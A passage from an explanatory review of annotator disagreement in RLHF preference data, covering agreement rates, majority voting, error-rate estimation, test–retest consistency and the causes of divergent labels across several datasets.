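Annotators can also produce this rate without guessing. Suppose every label is a sincere and stable preference, but about 16% of annotators, or six or seven in a team of 40, always prefer the response that the others reject. They might want short answers where their colleagues want long ones, in a dataset where one response is always longer. Two annotators drawn at random would then agree 72.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that preference data typically has no "true label" because annotators can sincerely disagree in this way.

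The table shows what further data would look like in each case, assuming a large pool of annotators who do not remember their earlier choices.

| | Independent errors | Coin-toss items | Fixed minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Three annotators all agree | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Five annotators all agree | 41% | 49% | 41% |
| Five annotators split 3–2 | 19% | 34% | 19% |
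| One annotator repeats the same choice | 72.6% | 72.6% | 100% |
| Agreement within any particular pair of people | About 73% | About 73% | Either 100% or 0% |

Having annotators rate the same items again reveals the fixed minority, because its members choose the same way every time. But it doesn't distinguish independent errors from coin-toss items, because in both cases the annotator makes a new guess each time.

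Collecting several labels per item can separate those two, but three labels are not enough. With two options, three annotators either all agree or split 2–1, and a 2–1 split contains one agreeing pair out of three. If the pairwise agreement rate is A, the share of unanimous items must therefore be (3A − 1)/2, whatever the cause of the disagreement. The research-report comparisons had 71.4% pairwise agreement, which gives 57.1%, close to the reported 57.8%. So the unanimous share gives almost no information beyond the pairwise rate.

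*TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, illustrates the problem. It used a three-label version of the inversion to estimate an accuracy of about 84% from 71.7% pairwise agreement among three experts. As a check, it predicted that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of items, and the observed share was 59.0%. But 71.7% pairwise agreement already means that all three agree on at least 57.5% of items, and the share is higher only if all three give different labels on some items. Even if the experts had chosen between two of the labels by coin toss on the hard items, the prediction would have been off by less than two points.

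Five labels per item are much more informative. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%, for a pairwise agreement of 57.6%. At that agreement rate, independent errors would produce 4–1 splits on 39% of pairs and 3–2 splits on 45%. If instead some pairs were coin tosses and the rest were unanimous, the figures would be 27% and 53%. The designers' votes are much closer to the pattern for independent errors, so their low agreement does not come from a mix of impossible comparisons and easy ones. However, a fixed minority would produce the same splits as independent errors, so the vote counts cannot rule one out.

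Zhu and colleagues looked for factions in another way, by counting the prompts on which most designers preferred image A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. Random rankings would produce such a cycle on 21% of prompts, and factions with unrelated tastes would produce more. The observed rates ran from 6% to 15% across nine criteria, and four were significantly below 21%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common preference, with individual noise added. This is good evidence against several factions of similar size, but the test would miss a small minority with exactly opposite tastes, because the majority vote would follow the larger group's ranking and never form a cycle.

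To find such a minority, an analyst needs to know who gave each label. If the same people label many of the same items, the analyst can then compute agreement for each pair of people. A careless annotator agrees with everyone about half the time, while a member of an opposed minority agrees with most people less than half the time and with a few people almost always. In each of the two *TASTE* panels, one designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on most criteria. Zhu and colleagues advise against excluding these designers and suggest giving their labels less weight or collecting a second round of annotation.

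### What a majority vote does

Many teams respond to disagreement by collecting three labels and keeping the majority choice. If errors are independent and each annotator has accuracy p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p is 84%, the majority is right about 93% of the time, so voting reduces the error rate from 16% to about 7%.

When annotators' labels on an item are effectively coin tosses, a majority vote of three is no more accurate than a single label. The developer pays for three labels but gets no more information than one would provide, and the result looks more trustworthy than it is.

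If a fixed 16% of annotators hold a minority preference, that preference wins a three-person vote only when at least two of the three annotators share it. Its share of the labels falls from 16% to about 7%, and with five annotators it would fall to about 3%. The arithmetic is the same as for independent errors, but here the vote removes opinions. A developer cannot tell from the labels' increased consistency whether they have also become more accurate.

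In OpenAI's summarisation study, a majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This allows a rough test of what caused the disagreement. If annotators and researchers had made independent errors at equal rates, the vote should have raised agreement to about 78%. If all the disagreement had come from items where each person's choice was effectively a coin toss, agreement would have stayed at 72%. Coin tosses therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement. But agreement would also have risen to about 78% if a minority taste were equally common among annotators and researchers, so the gain does not show that the outvoted annotators were wrong.

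### Whether human agreement limits a reward model

Researchers often treat the agreement rate between people as the highest accuracy a model could reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its 71.4% pairwise agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. Its best model reached 65.68%, and the researchers infer that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous comparisons rather than limited model capacity.

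This reasoning is wrong because a model can match annotators more often than they match each other. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A. A model that always predicts A will match a randomly drawn annotator 80% of the time, but two randomly drawn annotators will match each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because the second one sometimes holds the minority view.

In general, if a share s of annotators prefers A on some item, the best possible prediction is right with probability max(s, 1 − s). The accuracy ceiling is the average of this quantity over all items. Writing L for the majority's lead on an item, |2s − 1|, the ceiling is ½(1 + the average of L) and the agreement rate is ½(1 + the average of L²). L lies between 0 and 1, so its average is at least the average of its square and at most the square root of that average. Hence

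A ≤ ceiling ≤ ½[1 + √(2A − 1)].

For InstructGPT's screened contractors, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between 72.6% and about 84%. It is 72.6% if the disagreement comes from coin-toss items, and about 84% if it comes from independent errors or a fixed minority. OpenAI's reward models, at 72.4% accuracy, may therefore have been almost at the ceiling or more than eleven points below it. These limits apply to a model that isn't given the annotator's identity. If the disagreement comes from a fixed minority, a model given that identity could in principle predict every label correctly.

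The research-report model was tested on majority votes of three experts, which are easier to predict than a single annotator's labels. By the same reasoning, the accuracy ceiling for predicting such a vote lies between 71.4% and about 92%. The model had therefore closed between 37% and 73% of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. The claim that it had closed most of the gap holds only near the upper end of that range.

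Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random according to the same probabilities, and a simple model was trained on 1,000 of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The inequality above, restated for kappa with balanced labels, allows a model-annotator kappa anywhere from 0.16 to 0.40. The model did better because it always chose the more probable label, whereas the annotators chose it only most of the time.

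Since the simulated annotators were identical, they could equally represent one person labelling everything twice. Test–retest consistency is therefore not a ceiling on model performance either. Richie and colleagues also found that a model could beat human agreement when the annotators applied different thresholds, but could fall short if it lacked information that the annotators used. In that case the missing information limits the model's performance, and human agreement is no guide to how far the model could improve.

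Real models have agreed with people more closely than people agree with each other. Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model matched the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, and their average pairwise kappa, weighted by the distance between ratings, was 0.531. A model judge scored between 0.532 and 0.581 against each person and 0.729 against their consensus. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) similarly shows that agreement between human markers of school essays understates the achievable score, and that the gap is larger when the markers are noisier.

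Teams can also set the accuracy ceiling too high. Zhu and colleagues give 74.1% as the accuracy of a typical designer against the panel. This is the average share of the five designers who sided with the majority, so it counts each designer's own vote. Five designers voting by coin toss would average about 69%. Given the designers' pairwise agreement of 57.6%, the ceiling for predicting another designer's choice is between 57.6% and 69.5%.

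### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If annotators differ in accuracy, their agreement rates can show who is more reliable, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose annotators X and Y agree on 74% of comparisons, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%. If their errors are independent, 2A − 1, where A is a pair's agreement rate, is the product of the two annotators' advantages over guessing. An annotator's advantage is twice their accuracy minus 1. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve X and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, the square of X's advantage. X's advantage is therefore 0.8, so X is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Y and 70% for Z.

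Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for use in medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which is a table of the probabilities that they will give each label to each type of item. For example, a cautious annotator might flag 95% of harmful responses but also 30% of harmless ones.

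The computation can start with majority votes as provisional answers. It estimates each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with those answers, then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators who look more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. Category 1 contains 20% of items, and the first two annotators wrongly assign 40% and 30% of category 2 items to it. The third annotator wrongly assigns 10% of category 1 items to category 2. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the majority's answer has only an 11% chance of being correct.

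The method assumes that annotators' responses are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the key assumption. Coin-toss items violate it because all annotators guess on the same comparisons. Given three labels per item and a 72.6% agreement rate, the method would estimate accuracy at 84% for every annotator and 93% for the majority votes, though more than half of those votes would be coin tosses. Other researchers have added item difficulty to the model, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether data can determine the parameters of these more complex versions.

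The method also assumes that a true label exists and that annotators do not mostly work against it. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that it cannot separate "the truth from the lies" if too many annotators are adversarial. If a fixed 16% of annotators held the minority preference, the method would treat the majority's preference as the truth and estimate that the minority was wrong every time. A developer acting on that estimate would dismiss six or seven people whose labels were consistent.

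## Whether annotators agree with themselves

Giving those six or seven people the same comparisons again would show that their choices are stable. If everyone repeated the comparisons, the developer could also work out how much of the team's disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators.

Suppose annotator i chooses response A with probability s_i each time they see a particular pair, and does not remember earlier answers. They repeat their choice with probability s_i² + (1 − s_i)², and they match annotator j with probability s_i s_j + (1 − s_i)(1 − s_j). Averaging over a large pool of annotators gives

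test–retest consistency − agreement rate = 2 × the variance of s_i across annotators.

The gap between how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another is zero when they all have the same tendencies and apply them unreliably. It grows as stable differences between annotators increase. If annotators agree with themselves 90% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, 10 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between them would appear even if one person answered twice. The other 17 come from stable differences between people.

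The calculation needs both rates for the same items, and few projects collect them. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed the language-processing literature in *Consistency is Key* and found that researchers rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves.

### Missing opinions and improvised ones

Ghafouri and colleagues argue for such checks in a position paper for ICML 2026. They say developers have spent years refining how to combine annotators' answers but have put almost no effort into checking whether those answers express preferences at all. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, they called only for systematic examination of the assumption that annotators' answers express preferences. The final version asserts that the answers often do not reflect genuine preferences, and that claim about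 frequency needs figures to support it.

Their categories come from survey research and psychology. Converse's survey respondents seem to have given political opinions because someone asked for them. Later researchers found that survey answers change a lot when "I don't know" is an option, and that non-attitudes don't predict what people do or fit with their other views.

The idea of constructed preferences comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who set it out in 1995. One symptom is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. A developer who converts ratings into comparisons could therefore get the opposite of what annotators would have chosen directly.

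Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering Converse's questions, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences. They are mainly concerned about value-laden judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

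The threshold accounts for some of this. The researchers chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, whatever its size.

An appendix gives a second PRISM figure, 54.9%, at the same similarity threshold but from 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and doesn't explain the difference. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same prompt, since PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening message. The task asks participants to score those replies differently. The paper's statement that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs seems to come from this larger set too, so 19.9% is the safer figure. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical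 replies.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues generated versions of each prompt at graded levels of harm and kept up to two of them, so two similar prompts in the dataset may differ on purpose. They expected four of the seven pairs to differ in harm. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered worse, so these cases are not annotator errors.

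### The 44 exact repeats

A cleaner test uses the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same model's identical reply to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand, considering the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether criteria conflicted, and whether a stable preference was plausible.

| Category | Cases | Example, with one person's scores | Suggested handling |
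|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real opinion | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: built on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether a celebrity is a good role model: 87, 54 | Ask the question better; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
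| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | Use for training |

The 57% is a share of inconsistencies, not of ratings. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The 25 cases are 3.7% of the 683 similar pairs, but the researchers did not sort the inconsistent pairs that were not exact repeats. The cases are also not all independent, since a greeting with three different scores can produce three pairs.

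The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment, and they report no agreement rate for it. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 inconsistencies on subjective, value-laden or creative tasks. They treat this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had used the type of content to decide the category, so some pattern like this was inevitable.

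Carelessness would explain several of the non-attitudes at least as well as a missing opinion would. One annotator scored an accurate answer about the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby, at 89 and then at 15. Someone who recognises a correct answer has a reason to score it highly both times, so the 15 looks more like a slip.

Participants may not always have rated identical replies on separate occasions, because after the opening message PRISM showed them two replies from the same model side by side. Other identical replies may have come up at different points in a conversation, where the same words can suit the conversation better or worse. Participants also rated replies on a slider that showed no numbers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings.

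The greeting scores are still useless to a developer, whether the annotator had no opinion or was not concentrating. The remedy depends on the cause, because paying people to concentrate will not help if they have no opinion about a greeting like "Hi there!"

### The same request in different words

The researchers judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of scores, 70.8% were within 15 points, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to constructed preferences, with annotators reacting to whichever words stood out.

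The rate varied by subject. It was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about a bank's executives, which nearly everyone rated close to zero, and about 23% across the two technical pairs. The overall rate of 16.7% is therefore an average of one easy pair and two hard ones, and a different mix would change it.

It also depends on whether the prompts are equivalent. The average rating was 79.6 for one reactor prompt and 64.7 for the other, so annotators as a group thought the first was worse. They may have been swayed by the phrasing, or noticed that one prompt stated the danger more openly. For the other technical pair, about finding flaws in software, the averages were almost equal, so some annotators rated the first prompt higher and others the second. But one of those prompts rules out exploiting the flaws, and under the researchers' own criteria a stated protective aim should lower the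 rating.

For the four pairs that the researchers expected to differ, annotators rated the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases. The researchers thought these reversals were probably non-attitudes, but allowed that some annotators may have unusual values. Another explanation is possible for the pair about self-injury, where one prompt says that the user wants to avoid the risks. An annotator who suspects that people invent such reasons to get around safeguards could sensibly rate that prompt as more harmful.

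In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, two (about 13%) scored equivalent items at least 15 points apart.

### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency makes harm labels more lenient, but they used a different measure for this. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on a theme alike, which the researchers treat as consistency.

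This ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency because prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who rates a question about how schools store records differently from a request for pupils' personal details will have a higher ratio than one who rates every privacy prompt at 90.

Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it, and the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65. The limits of the scale may explain part of this correlation. Suppose one annotator rates ten prompts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and a stricter one rates each prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. If the five highest-rated prompts form a theme, the first annotator's ratio is 0.27 and the stricter one's is 0.12. The stricter annotator looks more than twice as consistent, even though both rank the prompts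 in the same order apart from the three that the stricter one ties at 100.

The 13.2 points is the gap in average ratings between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. The paper mistakenly describes this gap as the shift in average ratings from removing inconsistent annotators.

The paper's best-known figure is 18.6%, the share of prompts on which removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

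The simulation removed half the annotators rather than only the worst few, and the remaining half was stricter, so the verdicts on some borderline prompts were bound to change. PluriHarms includes many such prompts by design. The researchers report no comparison with removing a random half. A changed verdict may also be better or worse than the original.

As Ghafouri and colleagues stress, the ratios do not identify bad annotators. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratios, and differences between people accounted for only about a ninth. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. It is therefore hard to justify discarding all of a person's labels because their average ratio is high.

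### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the statistical objection that a developer could add a reliability parameter for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model to account for inconsistent labels. They reply that a label with no opinion behind it should be excluded, while a label that depends on wording means the question should be improved, and that a single noise parameter cannot distinguish the two cases. This is a good reply, but their further claim that ordinary noise models cannot represent a tendency toward leniency depends on the disputed link with strictness.

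The researchers argue that averaging many labels may not remove an influence that pushes most people the same way, contrary to the view that inconsistencies average out. The reactor prompts would be a good example of this if they are equivalent, because averaging about 90 people's scores still left a gap of 15 points.

They respond to the suggestion that annotators were simply not paying attention by saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, but they give no figures for this group. They also point out that inconsistency varies with wording and content. However, attention may vary with content too, since a greeting, for example, is easy to skim.

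Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to rank the rest, because with 20 repeats, a consistency rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

They also consider whether human feedback will matter less as developers turn to automatic checks and synthetic data. They argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that the same faults can carry over to model judges, because developers validate those judges against human labels. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets, and they have not shown that removing inconsistent labels produces a better reward model.

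### Repeated choices

An annotator's ratings can drift without changing which responses they prefer. Someone who scores every response ten points lower on a bad day still ranks them in the same order, and most reward models learn from that order.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) is more directly relevant because participants chose between responses. Three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, they preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 repeated comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. Participants were judging answers to their own past questions, so they are very unlikely to have misunderstood what the user wanted.

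The other 32% includes people who moved to "about the same" as well as people who switched sides. Participants in the full study chose "about the same" 18% of the time, so random answers would have matched an earlier preference only about 41% of the time. If people had settled preferences and every change were a switch of sides caused by independent mistakes, a 68% repeat rate would mean that each answer matched the person's settled preference 80% of the time.

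With 75 comparisons, the 95% range for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. Each participant judged different material, so the study has no rate of agreement between people to compare with the 68%.

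Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found much more consistent annotators. Their eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. For each of three kinds of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, and no rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time. The annotators therefore seem to have differed consistently in what they counted as similar, or in how they used the scale.

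But judging similarity differs from judging preference, because deciding whether two answers use the same bullet points doesn't require weighing honesty against kindness. The study is also small. With 24 repeats, larger changes could happen about 12% of the time and still not appear. The study does show that annotators can have low agreement with each other while each is highly consistent, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

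### Asking annotators to check their own labels

Another approach is to show annotators their earlier labels and ask whether they still accept them. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after annotators had rejected some of their own, and 0.69 after they had also judged one another's. The annotators themselves therefore considered some of the original disagreement to be error, though the rise after peer review could partly reflect people rejecting a defensible minority reading.

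People may be too willing to accept a label that they believe is theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that asking people to choose again without showing them their earlier answer is a stricter test than asking them to confirm it. It doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, since someone can overlook a swap and still make the original choice if asked again.

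### What consistency cannot show

An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will agree with themselves perfectly when a comparison is repeated with the responses in the same places. Qiu and colleagues reversed the order, which exposes this habit.

Test–retest checks also miss annotators who consistently misread the question. Someone who didn't realize that Anthropic's red-teaming task asked for the more harmful response, and chose the safer one every time, would have a test–retest consistency of 100% but supply the opposite of the intended label. Similarly, the crowdworkers who liked plausible but broken web links would probably have liked them again if asked a second time.

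For this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. To find misreadings, they recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria, and checking statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups. But consistency is not always necessary, because a person who finds two responses equally good may choose A today and B tomorrow without making a mistake either time.

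## Why annotators choose different responses

Asking an annotator to repeat a comparison can show that their choice is stable, but not why they made it. Researchers have looked for reasons by reading the disputed items, changing the question, and giving the same items to language models.

### Reading the disputed comparisons

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets and released the individual annotators' labels, which the datasets' creators had published only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference comparisons, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 response pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two directly. The researchers treated a one-point difference in an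 annotator's ratings as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

Zhang and colleagues called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count more, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

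These figures don't measure how much of the disagreement is error. The share of pairs with at least one dissenter grows with the number of annotators. Four annotators who each independently made errors on 12% of pairs would disagree on about 40% of pairs.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes, grouped into four classes, from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset.

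| Class | Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which meaning of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
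| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | Whether a response has a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

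A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

In one HelpSteer2 example, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. One response was written in the server's voice and described the server as robust and scalable. The other agreed to pretend and displayed a prompt for typing database commands. An annotator who thinks the user wants a talking character will choose the first response, and one who thinks the user wants to practise commands will choose the second. Annotators cannot resolve this ambiguity by being more careful, though the user could have avoided it by adding a sentence.

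A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed factors such as style in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person's preference. The request is clear and both answers are sensible, so the choice depends largely on how much the annotator wants to read.

The refusal categories come closer to moral disagreement. For example, one MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response listed some, and the other said physical discipline is not acceptable. Allowing for overlap, refusals played a part in between 20% and 45% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, but at most 8% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the difference.

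In both datasets, most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined were about taste or unclear requests, not moral values. In mental-health safety testing, however, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores cannot reconcile.

### How well the causes explain the disagreement

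Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that a careful person could have chosen either response. The "errors" in their list of causes are mistakes in the responses, and the list has no category for annotator carelessness. If an annotator meant to choose the short necklace answer but clicked on the long one, Zhang and colleagues would have counted this as a disagreement about verbosity.

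The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators. They also report no comparison with pairs on which annotators agreed. The responses in those pairs presumably often differ in length and layout too, and if they differ as much, length and layout explain little of the disagreement.

The researchers' agreement with each other about causes was moderate. Kappa, which counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were also small, at 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so the verbosity figures have a margin of error of 10 to 14 percentage points. Verbosity is probably the most common cause, but the order of the others is much less certain.

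Some separate evidence suggests that inattention isn't the main cause of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of each response annotators read, and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more. This evidence is weak, because people can read every word without thinking about it.

For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on the reasoning in toxic comments, annotators sorted their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. The share rose to at least 72% for every question once they corrected their errors and set aside "orthogonal" disagreements, where they accepted the other labels as equally correct. They considered most of the remaining disagreements subjective, and usually thought the other person's interpretation was valid. The 72% combines corrected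 errors with compatible answers, so it does not show how common either was.

Differences in expertise could be another cause. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, counting ties as an answer. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite responses in 9.2% of these. This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because random errors could produce a similar rate. If four equally skilled people each made independent errors 16% of the time, two teams of two would choose opposite responses in about 7% of the cases where both teams were unanimous.

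Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. In the MT-Bench and Llama 2 studies, annotators had agreed more when the models were unequal. We would expect Jha's result if people were disagreeing about style, but the result depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half of the pairs.

### Disagreement caused by the question

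Annotators may agree about two responses and still choose differently when the question combines helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete and well-organised answer. Two annotators could agree that the second follows the request better and that the first is safer, but when asked only which is better, they may give opposite answers because one annotator puts helpfulness first and the other safety.

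Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and compared the results with single overall preferences on responses from the same round of training. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the combined question. Researchers also checked a tenth of the labels, and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions but less than 80% of those from the combined one.

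Separating the questions therefore reduced disagreement from 38% to between 31% and 33%. It did not settle how much helpfulness is worth giving up for safety. Separate questions leave that trade-off to the developer, who can at least make it openly and in the same way for every pair, whereas a combined question leaves each annotator to make it privately.

Annotators may also judge the wrong thing. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. They fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely and the task was to judge the reply.

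Other annotators objected to replies that changed the subject without correcting the user, or that asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues blame the disagreement on the policy, which did not say whether deflection was good enough. They acknowledge that an unclear policy is often hard to tell apart from a difference in values, because clarifying the policy means choosing whose view it will follow. The labels alone also don't show whether an annotator misread the instructions or understood them and disagreed.

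Better instructions can greatly increase agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political-science studies. For one study, they had to identify discussion of an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. But they were relabelling texts they had already seen, using rules they had written themselves, so new annotators might gain less.

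### Choosing between acceptable responses

A preference comparison can also make people look divided when they would accept either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Someone who prefers one date may well accept the other.

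In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, mostly on value-laden local subjects. Three participants saw each prompt, and they could accept any number of responses. Participants accepted more than one response in 70.1% of these judgments. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority support. For example, on a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response that gave practical advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

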